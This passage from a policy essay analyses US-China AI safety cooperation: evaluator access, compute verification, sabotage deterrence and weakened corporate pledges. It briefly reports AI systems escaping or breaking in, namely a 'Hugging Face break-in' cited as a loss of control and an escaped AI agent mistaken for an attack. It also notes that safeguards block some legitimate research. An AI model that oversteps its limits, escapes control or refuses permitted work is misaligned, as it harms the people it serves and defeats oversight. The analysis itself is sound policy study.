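| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can challenge them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The limit on publishing what staff say could matter a great deal. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not know what was withheld.

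Both arrangements improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. But OpenAI's new terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

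Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their planned work valuable, but agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem fair. METR and Transluce plan to check the parts of a testing duty that a published score can't show. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

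Access is of limited use without enough time to study the material. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who delegate analysis to AI need to check a sample of its work themselves.

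A company can check a rival's promise without seeing everything the evaluator sees. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to run a certain test before every release, each would mainly want a trustworthy yes or no on whether the other had run it. METR works with both and could provide that answer. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic notes that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Redactions would do little harm as long as they removed the supporting details and left the conclusion.

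Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and could end the arrangements, because the White House accord only expresses a belief that companies "should" have audits, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless* emphasises. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never show an assessor, although usually long after the event. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

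These arrangements would be harder to extend to China. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a company during development. The Chinese state could check its own companies, but the United States would have to believe the Chinese state. The Chinese state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian made a similar complaint, writing that substantive talks could take place only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

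### Records, inspections and intelligence

Checks on computing power depend less on what a company or government chooses to disclose. They also suit a limit on training better, because a large cluster of chips is a physical installation that needs electricity and cooling.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Whether a company ran its tests and acted on them | What happens in companies that admit nobody | Working at Anthropic, starting at OpenAI, no standing role in China |
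| Records of computing use | How much work the declared chips did | Work on undeclared chips, or how capable a model is | No proven system that rival states would trust |
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are at a site and whether the records fit them | What happens at other sites or between visits | No agreement between the United States and China |
| Intelligence gathering | Large buildings, power supplies and purchases | What the chips inside are computing | Both governments already do it |

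Intelligence is the only one of these methods that needs no consent. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is serving chatbots, training a new model or doing both. Spies might find out, but a government often can't reveal a spy's evidence of a breach without exposing the spy. It could respond privately but would struggle to convince allies whose help it needed for sanctions.

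Records could make checks more precise. Under the agreement proposed in War on the Rocks, laboratories and cloud providers would keep records that reveal any tampering, and a joint secretariat would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if the two didn't match. A further step would be to build chips that can prove cryptographically how they were used without disclosing the training method. Inspectors could then confirm that a training run stayed below the limit while learning little else.

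It is still uncertain whether such a system could prove compliance to a powerful state without revealing secrets. Even a series of innocuous totals might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Better AI increases this risk, because a system that is better at spotting a prohibited run is also better at drawing other conclusions from the same data. A government has to consider what its rival might infer years later from records it hands over today.

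The standard of proof should also be high for a training limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to break an agreement, and suggests that verification and enforcement should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would normally take a month would take over eight years. By this standard, checks can leave cheating possible as long as they make it too slow to be useful.

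Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If three independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In the earlier example, where a rival gains 10 from a breach and loses 40 from the response, any one method would be enough to deter it. If the rival gained 25, deterrence would take all three. The calculation fails if the methods share a weakness, such as when inspectors and analysts rely on the same list of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, finds that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but are much less clear about how to combine them without creating new vulnerabilities.

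Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would rely on these methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can proceed safely. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust each other. Restrictions on research would be harder to check than limits on training, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre.

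The tools for such a treaty aren't ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want faster work on verification, though they aren't certain pacing is a good idea. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, whose mechanisms vary in maturity. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which matters because neither government is likely to trust a system that only the other side designed.

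David Sacks is therefore roughly right about a training limit today, but he treats the gap in tools for checking one as permanent. Governments could begin to close that gap without agreeing to any limit, by testing record-keeping and inspections at a data centre that holds no secrets.

### Responding to a breach

Detecting breaches deters them only if a response follows soon enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, how long the response can be delayed depends strongly on how dangerous the rivals think racing is.

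Ending cooperation is the mildest response. If China failed to report a serious incident, the United States could stop sharing its test methods. This works only to the extent that China values those methods. Ending cooperation can also hurt the side that does it. A government that closes the incident channel to punish a rival for failing to send a warning will also miss any later warnings the rival would have sent through it.

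Resuming the race is a stronger response to a broken promise of restraint, and the threat to do so is often believable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But resuming the race brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. It would also be far out of proportion to a late incident report, so rivals need responses of intermediate strength.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use pressure earlier, to get China to agree. They argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development if it refuses a mutual deal.

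The United States already restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, which makes it harder to use chips as leverage. A punishment deters only if good behaviour avoids it, so the United States would have to offer to relax some controls in return for compliance, or keep further ones in reserve. Amodei wants both continued restrictions and Chinese cooperation on pacing, but China may see little reason to cooperate if the restrictions stay whatever it does.

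In the War on the Rocks example, the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how they will respond. They could require an explanation for a late report, suspend technical exchanges after a second one, and reserve sanctions for a concealed training run. Knowing these responses beforehand would make a single misunderstanding less likely to start a race.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's project

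Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence first might gain the power to dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival.
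2. The rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project before it succeeds.
3. They can do so through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. This is cheaper and more likely to work than trying to win the race.
4. Each state expects its own project to meet the same fate, so none makes an all-out attempt.

Under the proposal, the fear of losing, which usually drives a race, becomes a reason for restraint. The proposal could also deter a government that doesn't care about keeping its promises. *Against racing to AGI* describes the proposal as worth further study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent and no better protection existed, but raises several objections.

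Sabotage may delay AI without stopping it. An attack on a data centre doesn't destroy knowledge of better algorithms, and progress in hardware would continue elsewhere. In time, developers might not need large data centres to go beyond today's frontier. A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to make AI safer.

The threat may also become more violent as defences improve. Even in wars between states with strong hacking forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. Advanced AI could help a project find and repair its weaknesses. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could threaten only missile attacks, and a missile attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war.

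An example with invented numbers shows how mistaken attacks could happen. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, and the expected harm from retaliation is 20 units. Attacking is worthwhile once the state believes there is more than a 40 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If covert sabotage reduces the expected harm from retaliation to 5 units, that threshold falls to 10 percent. The lower threshold makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but a state that acts on a suspicion of just over 10 percent will be wrong almost nine times in ten.

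Deterrence also requires shared beliefs. A government that doubts AI could ever give anyone such power won't expect an attack on its data centres, so the threat won't restrain it. If states train their AI systems to overpower a hostile rival, those systems may become more inclined to seek power, and so harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much difference this makes, because states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

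Sabotage would probably undermine other kinds of cooperation. A state that fears attack has good reason to keep inspectors away, since the layout of a data centre is useful to a saboteur. It would also be more likely to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack, which is the confusion an incident channel is supposed to prevent. Sabotage also faces David Sacks's problem, since a state that can't tell what its rival is training can neither verify a treaty nor know what to sabotage.

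The deterrence regime and an unrestrained race both risk nuclear war, and *Against racing to AGI* doesn't settle which risk is greater. Either way, a government should prefer an enforceable agreement if it can get one.

### The case for cooperation, tested

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for cooperation in four steps. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, then change one payoff at each later step. The last column is a new calculation, done the same way as in the cooperate-or-defect table, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back.

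| Step | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | *p* above 1/3 |

A joint race is less valuable because it leaves less time for safety. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Better safety techniques would not remove two dangers that *The Manhattan Trap* describes, a seizure of power and an attack by a rival.

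They doubt that the winner will dominate, because dominance may require a very large lead. Rivals can copy a leader's methods, steal its models or sabotage its work. An AI that rapidly improved itself might create a large enough lead, but the winner would also be more likely to lose control of it.

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the threshold of 1/3 is illustrative. After the third step in the table, racing against a rival that holds back is worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is better if there is any doubt that the rival will hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, which adds the benefits of cooperation. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 3.5 instead of 5, a state would need to be more than 67 percent confident that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

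The conclusion is less sensitive to doubts about domination. If winning alone is worth 4 after all and cooperation is still worth 5, the threshold rises to 1/2. If winning alone is worth 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. But the paper also acknowledges that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a joint race is worth −1, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

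In 2025, the paper also assumed that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. That assumption is less plausible now. Chinese companies still release open-weight models, but the Associated Press describes both countries as vying for a decisive advantage. The paper's claim that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race may still be true, but it is harder to rely on when leaders already talk as if a race is under way.

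The paper is also more optimistic about verification than its argument justifies. It argues that better algorithms could undermine sabotage by eventually making large data centres unnecessary, but that would also weaken a treaty that relies on monitoring data centres. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that algorithms pose a challenge for monitoring, but predicts that frontier AI will continue to need large clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. Deterrence and verification will both have time to work only if that remains true for some years.

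These points do not justify racing, which makes sense only if the prize is large and the danger is manageable. But they do mean that good arguments about the danger are not enough to secure cooperation. Cooperation also has to be worth more than winning alone, and each side needs evidence that the other is holding back.

### Promises that need little checking

Some promises are safe to make now because a party would gain little by breaking them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China should exchange information about emerging threats and good ways to detect and reduce dangerous AI capabilities. A government that received a useful method and ignored it would mainly endanger itself. The sender would still have to leave out anything that could help build a weapon.

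The 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans must control nuclear weapons is almost impossible to verify, since neither country will let the other examine its command system. Yet both leaders have their own reason to keep it, because a machine that can start a nuclear war without them threatens them too. The temptation to hand the decision to a machine could grow if one side feared that an attack would leave no time for a human to make it.

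A promise to warn the other side about criminals or terrorists who misuse AI is also fairly safe to trust, because the sender gives up little by warning and wants them stopped. A promise to warn about a country's own accidents needs more checking, because the country can benefit from staying silent.

Other promises don't need inspectors. If a government agrees to answer a test call within an hour, the caller knows whether it did. Breaking a promise not to release an open-weight model with certain dangerous abilities might be profitable, but anyone could download the model and test it.

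## How rivalry undoes an agreement

Even an agreement that rivals can verify may fail, because they keep competing after making it. This can happen in at least four ways: rivals make their promises conditional on each other's, suspect each other's motives, let other disputes interfere, and lose ground to competitors who promised nothing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do may lose business to a careless one. It can protect itself by promising to be careful only if its rivals are. But if every company does this, one careless company can release all the others from their promises.

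Anthropic moved towards conditional promises in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out which safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The February revision dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

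The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

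Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules, and one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone.

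The revised policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
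| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, clearly has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific |

The policy doesn't list the situation in the last row, where a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause. But that leaves the decision to the company when commercial pressure is greatest.

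The policy also requires strong evidence that competitors are careful. Two companies with the same policy could therefore face the stag hunt again. They could both be willing to delay, but neither would have to unless it could confirm that the other was careful.

OpenAI added a related clause to its safety policy in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

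OpenAI could loosen its safeguards and still meet its condition about overall risk, because once a rival's model will help anyone make a weapon, a second such model adds less danger. The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model have the same problem, since an airline benefits less from screening bags when dangerous ones can arrive from other airlines.

#### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and wrote that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that the signatories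 included people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up.

In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), one signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to investors that self-improving AI is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic's share filing does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps build the next.

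Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, as critics say, but it is less fair to say it did so quietly, because the company announced the revision and explained it at length. Some signatories also run AI companies.

The statement singles out Anthropic because, in the critics' view, no other developer presents itself as a safety company. This kind of criticism may lead rivals to conclude that it is safer to promise nothing, since a company that never promised to pause can't be criticized for withdrawing the promise. Critics could avoid this by also comparing what each company does.

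Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, in a reply that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. He pointed to safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. For example, it had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead.

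When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* also reports that he compared pacing to driving at 90 miles an hour when the company could do 200 and used to do 60. By that comparison, Anthropic would still be going faster than before. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's promise makes no exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic decides how long pacing is necessary.

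#### Spotting and repairing weak promises

A change in the wording of a safety policy is often an early sign that a promise is weakening. A company may turn a duty into a goal, or tie its safeguards to "comparable" ones elsewhere without saying who will compare them.

Conditional promises can still be useful, since in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis companies keep pacing only because each responds to the other. But such promises need a minimum standard that applies whatever rivals do, and someone other than the companies to decide whether the conditions hold. For example, three companies could each promise to delay a certain kind of model once an external evaluator confirmed that the other two had made the same promise and were keeping it. A legal requirement would be firmer and would avoid the competition-law problem. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee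 all the relevant developers.

### Safety as a weapon

A proposal to slow AI development may protect everyone, but it may also preserve the proposer's lead. A rival that can't tell which of these the proposer wants may reject the proposal even if the danger is real.

Chinese officials have voiced this suspicion openly. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, The Korea Times reports. In July, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". After Amodei's September essay on pacing, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

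The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei argued in the same essay that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip exports. He believes these controls let democracies negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. But a Chinese official would be hearing the request to slow down from someone who already wanted China to slow down.

American opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that it would help China. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Each government could fear a different kind of slowdown. One that bound only American companies would help China catch up, and one that came with tighter chip controls would hold China back.

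Americans also suspect each other's motives. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company exaggerated the danger to get rules that would suit it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) takes Clark and Amodei to be sincere. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

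A proposal is more convincing if the proposer has to give something up to make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is sincere. If sincere and insincere rivals would all make the same proposal, receiving it leaves that estimate at 50 percent. If the proposal requires a sacrifice that every sincere rival would accept but only one in five insincere rivals would, the chance that the rival is sincere rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

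By this standard, Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos is good evidence of sincerity because the delay hurt the company itself. Its support for chip controls is much weaker evidence to China. Amodei says this support has caused trouble with industry partners, but someone who only wanted to hold China back would support the controls too.

Negotiators should therefore consider which side a proposal burdens. Suspicion is likely to grow if the whole burden falls on the rival, or if officials start citing AI safety to justify trade restrictions. The Korea Times column recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side uses tariffs or chips to bargain for promises about safety. That will be difficult while the same officials handle both.

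A government could also adopt a rule before its rival does. The United States would have a stronger case for asking China to make its companies report incidents if American law already required the same of American companies. Such a law should worry American sceptics less than a slowdown would, because reporting incidents barely slows research.

### Disputes that spill over

A government that is angry about one matter may retaliate by withdrawing cooperation on another. Safety talks are easy to suspend because doing so doesn't disrupt trade. After falling out with the United States over Ukraine, for example, Russia refused most American help with nuclear security, even though the two countries still shared the danger.

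AI faced a similar test on September 8, 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of "malicious" distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that the copying also improves China's military and hacking capabilities.

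According to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*, the agencies said the companies sent their requests through several channels to get around access restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, said the same day that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models.

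China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. According to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The American complaint is mainly about evading restrictions and breaking terms of use, so the fact that distillation is common doesn't answer it. The Global Times complains that the agencies provided no evidence, although National Herald found more technical detail than in earlier accusations.

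The talks continued despite this and other disputes.

| Dispute in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| April: the United States makes a similar accusation of copying | In May, Trump and Xi discuss an official AI dialogue, which is not formally set up until September |
| September 8: US agencies accuse the six companies | The dialogue meets on September 20, and the leaders accept an incident channel five days later |
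| November: the United States restricts remote access to AI chips | The same week, Trump and Xi reach their understanding on human involvement in military decisions |

The November rule restricts Chinese companies' use over the internet of advanced chips they can't import. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent's department was therefore tightening controls on China while he negotiated with China about AI safety. He also said he expected no change in policy on exports of Nvidia's chips.

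The chip rule may have delayed the round of the dialogue expected in late November, but there is no public evidence that it did.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American policy towards China on AI, including chip controls, has blocked progress towards international safety rules. China made the 2026 agreements while the controls remained, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. A weaker version, that the controls keep cooperation shallow, is more plausible but hard to test, because Trump's opposition to global rules would limit cooperation anyway.

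Chip controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to develop its own. If Chinese companies come to rely on domestic chips, the United States will probably know less about how many chips they have. It will also have less to offer in return for a limit on their use.

The talks probably survived because they demanded little of either government and gave neither much to withhold. Deeper cooperation could be more fragile. If an exchange of test methods were worth 10 to China and 2 to the United States, to use invented numbers, the United States could suspend it during a dispute and deprive China of 10 while losing only 2 itself. If the exchange were worth 6 to each, suspending it would hurt both equally. An exchange that benefits both sides about equally is therefore less useful as leverage.

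The next test could come from Congress, which was considering sanctions on companies involved in illegal copying of American AI models, according to Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей*. If a dispute over sanctions began to spread to safety cooperation, the first sign might be a postponed meeting of technical staff, or an official making safety talks conditional on concessions over chips.

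The two governments could agree now that the incident channel will stay open during any dispute, and staff it with people who don't work on trade policy. They could also discuss distillation directly. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that future meetings could address it.

### Developers who sign nothing

An agreement to hold back a dangerous capability works only until outsiders develop that capability. The White House accord, for example, has no Chinese signatories, and Moonshot's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed ones.

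The value of such a short delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic gave a limited set of partners early access to Mythos so that they could fix security flaws before models like it became widely available. Suppose defenders have 200 critical systems to repair and can repair 30 a month. They will have repaired 90 if outsiders catch up in three months, and 195 if outsiders need six and a half months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity.

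Open-weight models make mistakes harder to correct. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can add a safeguard or stop offering the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall the copies or prevent users from removing the safeguards.

Rivalry encourages governments to promote these models anyway. According to ABC News, China wants its cheaper open models to be widely adopted around the world, and they have become more popular with American companies. Bessent responded in September that the United States needs more open-source models to counter China. Open models have benefits, since they lower prices and are easier for outsiders to study. But if each country releases stronger ones to win users from the other, any limit they agree on will be harder to maintain.

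Companies with weaker safeguards can also attract customers from stricter rivals. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons block some legitimate research, and Amodei says that rivals sometimes advertise their more permissive models to the scientists affected. A company that loses customers this way has a reason to loosen its own safeguards, whether or not the rival has signed an agreement.

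Evaluators can get early warning by testing how close each new open-weight model comes to the agreed limit. If the gap is closing faster than defenders can prepare, the signatories need to bring outsiders into the agreement or spend more on defence.

Any control on an open-weight model must be applied before its release. The American and Chinese governments could each require developers to test for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, before publishing a model's parameters. Both governments have reason to keep such abilities from terrorists. Each would still worry that the other was applying the rule leniently, but could check by testing the other's published models.

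Voluntary groups can try to make membership attractive. Sharing jailbreak warnings only with members would be a poor way to do this, since an outsider that missed a warning would have a more dangerous model. Government contracts would be a better incentive, because withholding them doesn't make anyone less safe.

### When competition helps safety

Competition can also make AI safer. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development is possible and its rivals have to follow. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the timing doesn't prove that its policy was the cause, but it is plausible that companies copied each other.

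Companies can also copy rivals that loosen their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI made some of its safeguards conditional on what rivals do, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. There is no evidence that one change caused the other, but both companies cited competitors' behaviour as a reason.

Competition should reduce the dangers an AI system poses to its buyer much more reliably than the dangers everyone shares, because buyers are more likely to reward safety that benefits them. A hospital will pay more for a system that doesn't invent facts, because it would suffer from the errors. It gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and may become frustrated if the safeguard blocks its own research.

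A lead, even a narrow one, can also leave room for caution. A company that is three months ahead can spend two months on extra testing and still release first. Anthropic's delay of Mythos suggests that companies sometimes do this. Under its current policy, the company promises such delays for highly capable models while it has a significant lead.

But every company can use this argument to justify trying to get a lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If its rivals believe the same, each will speed up to become the careful leader, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to be careful.

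Competition would be more useful if governments and other customers considered shared dangers when deciding what to buy. If external evaluators published comparable results on how well each model resists misuse, a government could buy only from companies that met a minimum standard, and insurers could charge the others more. Strong safeguards would then be a selling point, and a company that had them would be less likely to lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards.
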